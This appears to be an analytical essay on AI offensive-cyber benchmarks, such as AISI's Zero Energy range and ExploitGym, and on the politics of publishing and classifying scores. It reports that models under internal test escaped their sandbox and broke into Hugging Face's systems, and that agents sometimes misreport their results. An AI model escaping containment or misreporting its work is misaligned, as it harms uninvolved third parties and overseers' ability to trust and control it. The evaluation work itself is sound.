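Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on it, but AISI found that the model had got stuck in the office-style part of the network, so the failure was no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that the newer version was the first model to finish Cooling Tower.

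Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Even if the two versions were equally able, chance alone would give the newer one a lead at least as large as 6 successes to 3 almost one time in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement much more likely.

AISI found that models were still making progress at the full budget of 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have produced more completions. Among the older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had five runs each at the full budget instead of ten. These limits probably account for little of the gap between the older models and Mythos Preview, since older models tend to stop making progress early.

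AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access, but it did not claim that the model could attack well-defended ones. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another.

### Decoys and host defences

Researchers at Fudan University released *AgentCyberRange* in June 2026. Some of its networks have defences, including antivirus software, decoy machines that reveal intruders who connect to them, and a simulated operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The networks contain 156 internal machines in total. Anyone can download the set, whereas AISI runs its ranges itself.

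GPT-5.5, running in Codex, did best of the six systems in the study. Given only the address of an entry point, it completed 31.7% of the tasks that involve spreading through a network. With named flaws and hints, it completed 46.3%. On a separate set of website attack tasks, hints raised its score from 16.1% to 33.0%. These percentages are shares of individual tasks, so they can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 3 complete runs out of 10 on The Last Ones.

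The agents sometimes adapted their attacks to get past a machine's defences, but they also touched decoys, left warning signs and gave inconsistent results between runs. The same carelessness would not have counted against them on The Last Ones. Completing The Last Ones is therefore much weaker evidence that an agent could remain unnoticed than that it could carry out the attack.

### Zero Energy

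AISI's next range, Zero Energy, was much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, reviewed the design.

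The earlier ranges contained a route planted for the agent to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range has stronger security and no planted route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as having three separately managed parts, for corporate systems, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and the machines run automated protection.

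When designers plant a route, they know that a solution exists. AISI planted none in Zero Energy, so if every model had failed, nobody could have said whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. AISI also had no prepared chain of steps to count, which is probably why the published results include only full solutions and no average number of steps.

The agent started on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no login details. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems. To prove success, it had to recover an encoded copy of the administrator's password, which served much like a flag. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this objective. It had no internet access, so it couldn't look up help or reach real systems.

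AISI tested three OpenAI models. According to Constantin, it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, then unreleased, from 10 to 13 November 2026. AISI published the results on 1 December.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. Leaving that run out seems fair, because the model had not yet solved the range and still had chances to do so.

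The fastest of twelve runs, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Headlines used this time, but the median run took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also objects to articles that compared the five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. Building a network would be expected to take longer than breaking into one. A fair comparison would need human attackers on the same range.

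The median cost of $168 would buy less than three hours of a professional tester's work at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones. No model had finished every attempt on that network in the spring.

The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to AISI's technical report, quoted by Zorz. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Part of the reason may be that a planted route rewards an agent for recognising a known kind of weakness, and Zero Energy had no planted route. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network, so the newer models must also have had some ability that Sol lacked, at least within its time and token limits. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that Sol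 might have succeeded with more time or tokens, or with different prompts.

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, a much larger difference than tests of separate skills had suggested. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports results on individual tasks, GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on network attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 94%. A small difference in reliability can become a large one when an attack has many steps, and single tasks may not test original research at all.

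Twelve successes in twelve runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22% per run. More importantly, all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they show that the model is consistent on that network but provide only one data point about company networks in general.

### The head start and the missing defenders

Zero Energy was supposed to test an attack from outside, but a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They still had no login details. Thesis9 reports AISI's conclusion that the models effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if they had already gained a foothold.

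Because of this mistake, neither Astra model had to get through the outer defences, so these runs don't show whether either would have. The runs are still evidence that both models can get from a foothold to control of a well-protected part of the network. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also began after the break-in, so the mistake makes the starting positions more alike than AISI had planned. The head start can't have been enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had it too.

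The lack of a security team matters more for judging the danger to a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection, but nobody watched for intruders, and neither people nor AI systems responded to them. In a median run, defenders would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days to notice GPT-6 Astra. Whether they would have noticed depends on how visible the models' activity was, which the test did not measure.

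Other evidence gives some reason to think defenders would make a difference. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, from 85% to 100%, but hardly at all at evasion, where the scores were 52% and 51%. It also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's result, because the two testers may define "hardened" differently, and Irregular's targets lacked Zero Energy's accidental head start.

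AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't reflect performance in public use (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, AISI, 2026).

Zorz lists several smaller ways the simulation differed from a real network. AISI turned off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software had no security updates from September 2026 or later, although many real companies are also slow to install updates. The models only had to gain control, and didn't have to keep it, steal anything or cause damage.

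The network was also small, ran entirely on the company's own machines and had no real users. Thesis9 notes that these features could make it either easier or harder to attack than a real company's network. A larger company has more places to search, but it also has forgotten systems and employees who make mistakes, which often give attackers a way in. There is no obvious way to tell whether a real company would be easier or harder to attack overall.

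AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, or how much better they would do with a person guiding them. It calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is right for the models' ability on this range, but they might do worse against a company with an active security team.

AISI plans to give the next version of Zero Energy two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, so that AISI can measure what a model can do inside the network even if the model can't break in. It also intends to test models from other companies. Until it does, the results can't show whether OpenAI's models are better than Anthropic's or Google's at this kind of attack.

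The ranges do not yet have active defenders. In April, AISI said that it would build ranges with monitoring, protection on individual machines and real-time responses to incidents. Zero Energy supplied the protection on individual machines. A range with all three would show how often an agent finishes before someone stops it, which is closer to what a company wants to know.

### ExploitGym

A realistic range takes months to build and still gives results from only one network. The other kind of harder test uses many separate targets. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), the benchmark grew out of two separate plans, one by the group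 behind CyberGym and one at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. The academic researchers designed the test, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave advice and access to models.

ExploitGym tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into an attack that runs code without permission, whereas CyberGym only requires the agent to make a program crash. In ExploitGym, the agent receives the program's code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it. By default it doesn't receive the fix, which would reveal more about the cause. Because the agent doesn't have to find the flaw, ExploitGym gives more guidance than a range does.

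Each target creates a new flag and stores it where the agent has no authorised access, so a flag memorised from the web is useless. A captured flag counts only if a second AI agent reads the record of the run and confirms that the attack used the intended flaw. In a validation sample of 58 runs, one of the two judging systems agreed with human experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

In the main experiment, each model had one attempt of up to two hours at every task. The researchers turned off the models' external filters and the targets' standard defences, which make this kind of flaw harder to exploit. They then turned the defences on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

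| Model | Flags captured | Successes by the intended flaw | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 (17.5%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 (13.4%) | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 (6.0%) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 (1.7%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 (1.3%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 (0.8%) | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 (0.4%) | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on what counts as success. It exploited 31% more of the intended flaws but captured only 8% more flags, because GPT-5.5 more often got in through a different flaw. Wang and colleagues chose the stricter measure, exploiting the intended flaw, to keep the comparison controlled and to help defenders judge how serious a particular flaw is. The number of flags is arguably the better guide to the danger from attackers. The test conditions also differed slightly because Mythos Preview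 received an additional file of instructions.

On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 had 22 successes and Mythos Preview had 12. No other model had more than one. The researchers consider kernel attacks an especially strong sign of ability, because small differences between systems can ruin an attack and a failed attempt gives the attacker little information.

The standard defences stopped most of the attacks, but Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. The defences clearly had an effect, though its exact size is uncertain. Some of the lost successes may be due to chance, since a model won't always repeat a success even under identical conditions. The reruns also left out tasks that a model had failed the first time, some of which it might have solved on a second attempt.

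A model can also score low because it gives up. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and in the recorded runs it often stopped early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit. It may sometimes have been right, because some flaws in ExploitGym have no known working attack. The highest possible score is therefore unknown. Together, the models solved 239 of the 898 tasks, counting some runs in which Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had six hours. Mythos Preview was still finding new attacks after two hours, while Opus 4.6 had almost stopped finding them after 30 minutes.

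Scores have since risen. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which would be about 381 tasks on the full set. More time or more attempts could account for part of the increase over GPT-5.5's 13.4%, but the score is far above the 27% that all the May models reached combined. On the older test ExploitBench, OpenAI reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI rebuilt that test with flaws from the previous three months, the model scored 39.0%, according to noze. Harder flaws or contamination of the older set could explain the gap.

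ExploitGym also led to an attack on a real company. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the benchmark internally on models without their usual safeguards, in an environment with limited internet access. Decipher reports that the models, while trying to solve the benchmark, exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape the environment and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in produced no benchmark score, but it is direct evidence that such models can attack systems that nobody prepared for a test.

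## Why the results are politically sensitive

Hacking scores now influence whether and how companies release new models. These companies also run many of the tests, and the governments that check them have their own reasons to publish a result or keep it secret.

### What depends on a score

OpenAI rates its models by how much harm they could do. At the end of 2024, their rating for hacking was "low", the lowest of four levels. In the 2025 forecasting survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating would reach "medium" within a year, and Epoch AI records that it did. OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High". Constantin reports that in November 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with the top rating, "Critical". OpenAI revised its rating system in 2025, so the earlier levels may not correspond exactly to the later ones.

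OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, resembles the second condition. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Whether GPT-6 Astra deserves the Critical rating therefore depends partly on how "hardened" is defined.

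Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. This standard is much easier to meet than proving that a model is Critical, and it makes sense when the available tests are nearly saturated.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the possible Critical rating, relying on stronger safeguards. Its launch post describes a release to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users and businesses over the following days. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

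The share of requests that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried eight times would have about a 51% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the actual chance could be much lower or higher.

Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving it only to selected partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) describes government action on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June.

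Congress has considered making some tests mandatory. The Congressional Research Service lists a 2025 bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. Bills from late 2026 would let the government block dangerous models, though none had become law by early December.

If a law set a numerical limit on benchmark scores, the test conditions could determine whether a company may sell its product. If the limit had been 70% on Cybench in the autumn of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been below it with one attempt per task (60%) and above it with ten (76.5%). A usable limit would have to specify the number of attempts, the budget and the scaffold as well as the score.

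### Companies' reasons to publish or hold back

A high score is good advertising. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra lists the model's 100% on ExploitBench alongside its results in mathematics and computer use. The score is also evidence to regulators that the model may be dangerous.

Many forecasters in the 2025 survey expected fear of scrutiny to matter more than it did. Epoch AI later judged that they had overestimated companies' reluctance to publish, and it suspects this mistake also explains a small part of why the forecasters underestimated OpenAI's rating for biological and chemical risks.

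Good evidence supports Epoch AI's view. Anthropic kept publishing its Cybench scores as they rose to 100%. OpenAI gave its own models the rating most likely to alarm a government. It also published GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on the rebuilt ExploitBench, which noze considers more informative than the 100%.

But the forecasters were partly right, since o3 had no published Cybench score for months and the survey's final figure probably came from Anthropic alone. Published scores also don't show how many results companies withheld, so one year's record on one benchmark is weak evidence of how reluctant companies are to publish in general.

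Incentives have also changed since then. In 2025 a high Cybench score had few direct consequences. After the action against Anthropic in June 2026, companies had more reason to worry about how a government might respond to a high score. But Anthropic and OpenAI now have programmes that give security professionals access to strong hacking models, and those customers want evidence that the models work.

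A company that wanted to seem less dangerous could truthfully report a low score from a test with one attempt, a small budget and a simple scaffold. No published evidence shows that a company has done this to avoid a higher risk rating, but outsiders could detect it only if the company disclosed the test conditions. Results on newer, harder tests matter more than perfect scores on saturated ones. A company risks little by publishing a perfect score on a saturated test, since it reveals little that competitors and regulators don't already know.

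### The order for classified tests

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave government agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

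The order also required a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. CAISI has no stated role of its own, but the lead agencies must consult its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), among others.

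Public tests were already losing their value. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that his agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks and that the tests were "useless" by late 2025. That was too early to dismiss them all, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed on most of CyberGym's flaws when given one attempt at each. Slater also sells testing by AI agents, so he benefits if customers think the public tests are obsolete. By July 2026, though, his general complaint was fair for most of the older tests.

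Officials finished the White House's AI framework on time, but the White House would not release it. The framework itself is not classified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), although the benchmarks and thresholds are. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The secrecy drew objections. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune, called it "baffling" to have secret voluntary rules for such an important technology. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

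Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme. On 1 September it sued four government bodies to obtain the records (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy argues that the records would lose their value within weeks. New models were going through the review, and Congress had until 30 September to renew legal protections that the government says a related programme, GOLD EAGLE, needs.

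The government soon produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything of interest was blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

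### What secrecy protects

Classifying the test tasks keeps them out of training data and web searches. Secrecy also matters because tasks that resemble attacks on real government systems might show an enemy where those systems are weak. The exact threshold is sensitive because a company that knew it could adjust a model or its test conditions to stay just below it.

These reasons all apply less strongly to the framework's text. The administration could publish the rules on who may take part, how the government protects a company's files and what happens after a high score without revealing any puzzles. It may have other reasons for withholding the rules, such as promises of confidentiality to companies, but Fortune found it unclear whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside comment.

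Secrecy also creates a security problem. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems would become a target if they held sensitive details of models and cyber threats.

Without the results and methods, outsiders can't check whether the test measures the right thing. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Morning Dispatch that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Public tests have had many faults, including grading errors and exposed flags. AISI disclosed its own configuration mistake on Zero Energy when it published the results, but a classified test could contain a similar mistake without anyone outside the government learning of it.

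The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the checking. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

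This seems a sensible way to catch technical errors without releasing the puzzles. It would do less to build public trust, because the research centres depend on government money and would presumably have to keep most of their findings secret. The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, which it could do even if every benchmark stayed classified.

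Critics also complain that secrecy favours large companies. The Morning Dispatch names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants who would see the details. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* makes a similar case.

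The disadvantage is probably small for a developer whose models are far below the threshold. It is larger for a developer whose models are approaching the threshold, because they can't plan for a review without knowing what might trigger it. The framework also works badly for open-weight models. A company can give a closed model to the government, then to trusted partners and finally to the public, but once it publishes a model's files it can't restrict who uses them.

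The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme also has gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, but if a new model saturates the classified ones, the NSA won't have time to design a realistic replacement. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy network and four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on it.

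Whether the reviews are voluntary is disputed. Protect Democracy (2026) argues in a court brief that the executive branch has claimed new, undisclosed authority over advanced models. The government's suspension of Anthropic's model lends some support to this, since other companies may no longer feel free to refuse a review. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' willingness to comply.

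Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that AI agents under test acted against real outside systems several times in 2026, and that US officials finished the voluntary testing framework only weeks after some of these breaches. The incidents made it harder to accept testers' assurances without outside checks, because a badly contained test can harm people who have nothing to do with it.

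### Governments that publish results

Britain has been more open. AISI keeps its puzzles private but publishes its scores, many of its test conditions and some of its mistakes. It works closely with the NCSC, Britain's computer security authority, and in October 2026 the two joined in issuing the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*.

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, and they led to official advice the same day. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The NCSC responded with a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

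The NCSC told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It also considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* notes that none of the advice is new, but that the NCSC now wants organisations to act on it faster.

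The test supports the advice only indirectly. Exposing fewer systems helps keep attackers out, but Zero Energy didn't measure how well outer defences work. Still, if an intruder with a foothold can take control of a well-protected network for less than $200, preventing the foothold becomes more important.

The American government has also been open about some results. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor published success rates for individual Cybench tasks, so readers could check its totals. This was much more open than the classified process, although the Congressional Research Service points out that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency either.

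CAISI also compares Chinese models with American ones. In tests it ran with UK AISI in July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. This result is politically convenient for the US government, which made American "global AI dominance" a goal in an executive order. An American agency's finding that American models are ahead will draw suspicion from abroad, and people who can't see the private tasks can't check whether they are fair.

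One technical objection is that equal token limits hide the lower price of Chinese models, and another is that testers may have more practice with scaffolds that suit American ones. These comparisons also conflate how capable a model is with how dangerous it is. A weaker model that anyone can download without safeguards may help more criminals than a stronger one behind a company's filters.

Still, there is little reason to think the basic finding was made up, although the exact size of the gap is much easier to dispute. UK AISI took part in the July tests, and separate studies of open-weight models by UK AISI and Lyptus Research both found a lag of several months. Outsiders can also download open-weight models and test them on public benchmarks.

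### Publishing tasks and attack tools

Zhang and colleagues released Cybench's tasks and code in 2024 despite knowing that hacking agents could help attackers. They argued that defenders can also use such agents to test their own systems, and that the release added little risk because similar work was already public. They also thought that regulators needed evidence about what agents can do and that other researchers should be able to repeat the experiments.

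The argument that publishing a benchmark adds little risk was strong for Cybench, because contest organisers had already published the puzzles and working solutions, and the tested agents were weak. It is less convincing for newer work. A good scaffold can double the number of tasks a model solves, and might help a criminal to a similar degree. A large collection of real flaws with automatic scoring can also be used as training material.

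The value of repeatable experiments has become clearer since 2024. Milner and colleagues discovered that the Cybench puzzle that took humans longest to solve exposed its flag, and they could discover this only because the puzzle was public.

But publication leads to contamination and copied answers. A tester can limit both problems by publishing the methods and results but keeping the tasks private, as AISI does, or by releasing the tasks only after replacing them. Neither choice lets outsiders check the current test in full.

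Withholding a benchmark or model also loses much of its value if the ability spreads anyway. An analysis for RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that Mythos is one of a class of systems and that restricting one model can't contain the class. It cites OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and the progress that 360 Digital Security Group, a Chinese company, has reported with its own system for finding flaws. If this is right, withholding can give defenders some time but can't permanently keep the ability from attackers.

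*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) describes distillation, one way hacking ability spreads, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The new model gains some of the stronger one's abilities but not its safeguards. If the developer then releases the new model's files, anyone can use those abilities, even though the original company never published its model.

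Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In June 2026 he argued before a committee of the US Congress that defenders need agents capable of attack. Such agents can act as "friendly attackers" that find weaknesses in software and networks before criminals do, then help write and test the repairs. A defender with only a model trained to avoid every attack technique would miss weaknesses that an attacker's model could find.

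The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC make a related case in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. They see uses for AI in strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response to an attack. Benchmarks of hacking ability can help defenders choose an agent for strengthening systems, but are much less informative about the other two uses.

But someone still has to repair a flaw after it is found. A large software company may be able to test and install a repair within hours, while a small water company may not have anyone to do it. Meserole himself thinks that small operators with weak defences are especially exposed, because automation makes them worth attacking for the first time. Under the executive order, agencies are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.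 The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how the government would pay for the expanded services.

Defenders can benefit from strong attacking models without those models becoming public. Staged access, used in both Anthropic's programme and the voluntary framework, lets trusted organisations use the models before others can. The missing criteria for trusted partners matter because the value of staged access depends on who receives it. There is a strong argument for giving defenders offensive agents, but it justifies releasing them to everyone only if restricted access excludes too many of the people who need them.

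### A sudden jump or a long trend

Meserole also told Congress that the hacking abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5 continued a long trend rather than marking a sudden jump. AISI had reported in May that both models were well above its trend for task length, though it couldn't measure by how much. By December, after results from newer models, the NCSC was writing of a "major step change".

Meserole's main numerical evidence comes from a programming test, SWE-bench Verified. In early 2025 researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. At the start of 2026 the leading models scored around 80%. Mythos then scored 93%, which Meserole considers only slightly above the forecast.

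The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. A rise from 80% to 93% reduces the share of failed tasks from 20% to 7%, a drop of almost two-thirds. SWE-bench measures how well models repair ordinary software faults, which is related to hacking but isn't the same skill.

His other evidence is the security flaws that AI systems found in real software. One system found a flaw in a widely used database in 2024, a university team found 15 previously unknown flaws in spring 2025, and Google's agent had found about 20 by that summer. These cases show that the ability existed well before Mythos, but not that Mythos is on trend, because the counts stop months before its release and come from teams with different budgets and targets.

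The testimony also includes an example of a score being reported to politicians without its test conditions. Meserole told the committee that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench. Anthropic had run only 35 of the 40 tasks, and its corrected results also gave the older Opus 4.6 a score of 100%.

AISI's evidence is more relevant because it measures hacking directly and compares each model with earlier ones on the same tasks. Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks also puts both Mythos and GPT-5.5 ahead of trend, though GPT-5.5 by less. So the claim that they were on trend looks wrong for Mythos and doubtful for GPT-5.5.

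Meserole's broader point is better supported. Anyone who had followed the tests since 2024 would have expected strong hacking models by 2026 or soon after. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, which does not change that expectation much. Policymakers who were surprised had mostly missed the trend itself, not a sudden break from it.

Whether progress is described as steady or sudden has political consequences. If progress is steady, governments can strengthen the arrangements they already have, as Meserole recommends for sharing information. A sudden jump is a better argument for emergency powers. The Forum's members include the makers of both models, so they have an interest in the calmer account, though Meserole said he was not advocating specific policies. A dramatic account helps the NCSC do its job of persuading organisations to improve their security.

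### The Cyber Weapon Index

Companies that sell security have an interest in alarming results. In August 2026 Booz Allen, a consulting firm and large US government contractor with a cyber security business, published a ranking of 18 American and Chinese models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the Cyber Weapon Index, or CWI, and calculates it from two scores:

$$\text{CWI}=\frac{\text{VRS}+\text{KCAS}}{2}$$

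The Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) measures how well a model finds flaws in finished programs without seeing their source code. In the easier test, the model looks for planted flaws in a small amount of code. In the harder test, it searches much more code for flaws that Booz Allen itself doesn't know about.

The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far a model gets through the seven stages of an attack on a company's Windows network, from scanning the network to taking control of it. Each model attempts the attack both with and without login details. Booz Allen bases the scores on the network's records instead of the model's account, which is a strength because agents often misreport their results.

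Claude Mythos came first with an index of 80, the average of its scores for finding flaws (74) and for the network attack (86). The average hides which kind of attack a model is better at. A model that scored 100 for finding flaws and 20 for the network attack would have an index of 60, as would a model with those scores reversed, but the first would be suited to research and the second to breaking into networks.

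Booz Allen reports that only one of the 18 models could carry out the full attack, but also that four models reached full control of the network. Sanabria, a security analyst who reviewed the index in September, found this confusing. He thinks a model gets full credit only if it succeeds reliably. In an updated ranking from less than a week after the first, he counts two models that succeeded reliably, Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, and three that succeeded occasionally, including the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2.

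Booz Allen's recommendations would create work for contractors like itself. It urges the United States to gain "overmatch" (a decisive advantage) by developing AI for attack and defence faster, and wants a binding timetable for critical infrastructure to prepare. This commercial interest is a good reason to judge the scores separately from the advice, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. AISI's results also suggest that GPT-6 Astra is an unusually reliable network attacker.

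Sanabria likes the simplicity of the index and thinks its Windows network resembles those of many companies that criminals attack. His main complaint is that the index omits costs, because even a bill of tens of thousands of dollars might deter an attacker. AISI's figures partly address this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so cost may deter fewer attackers than he suggests, at least if they can get a strong model to carry out the attack.

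The description isn't clear, so he also assumes that nobody was defending the network. Booz Allen collected records from an intrusion detection system, but a system that records attacks for scoring doesn't necessarily stop them. A high KCAS is therefore better evidence that a model can move through a network than that it could do so before a security team intervened.

The VRS has a different weakness as a guide to present danger. A high score is better evidence of what a model could do for an attacker who wanted new flaws, such as a government spy agency, than of what ordinary criminals will do next. Sanabria has seen little evidence that criminals commonly use AI to discover new flaws, and thinks they have little need to while old ones still work.

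Sanabria says Booz Allen expects every model to do extremely well on both tests within six months. If that forecast is right, the Cyber Weapon Index will be saturated by early 2027.
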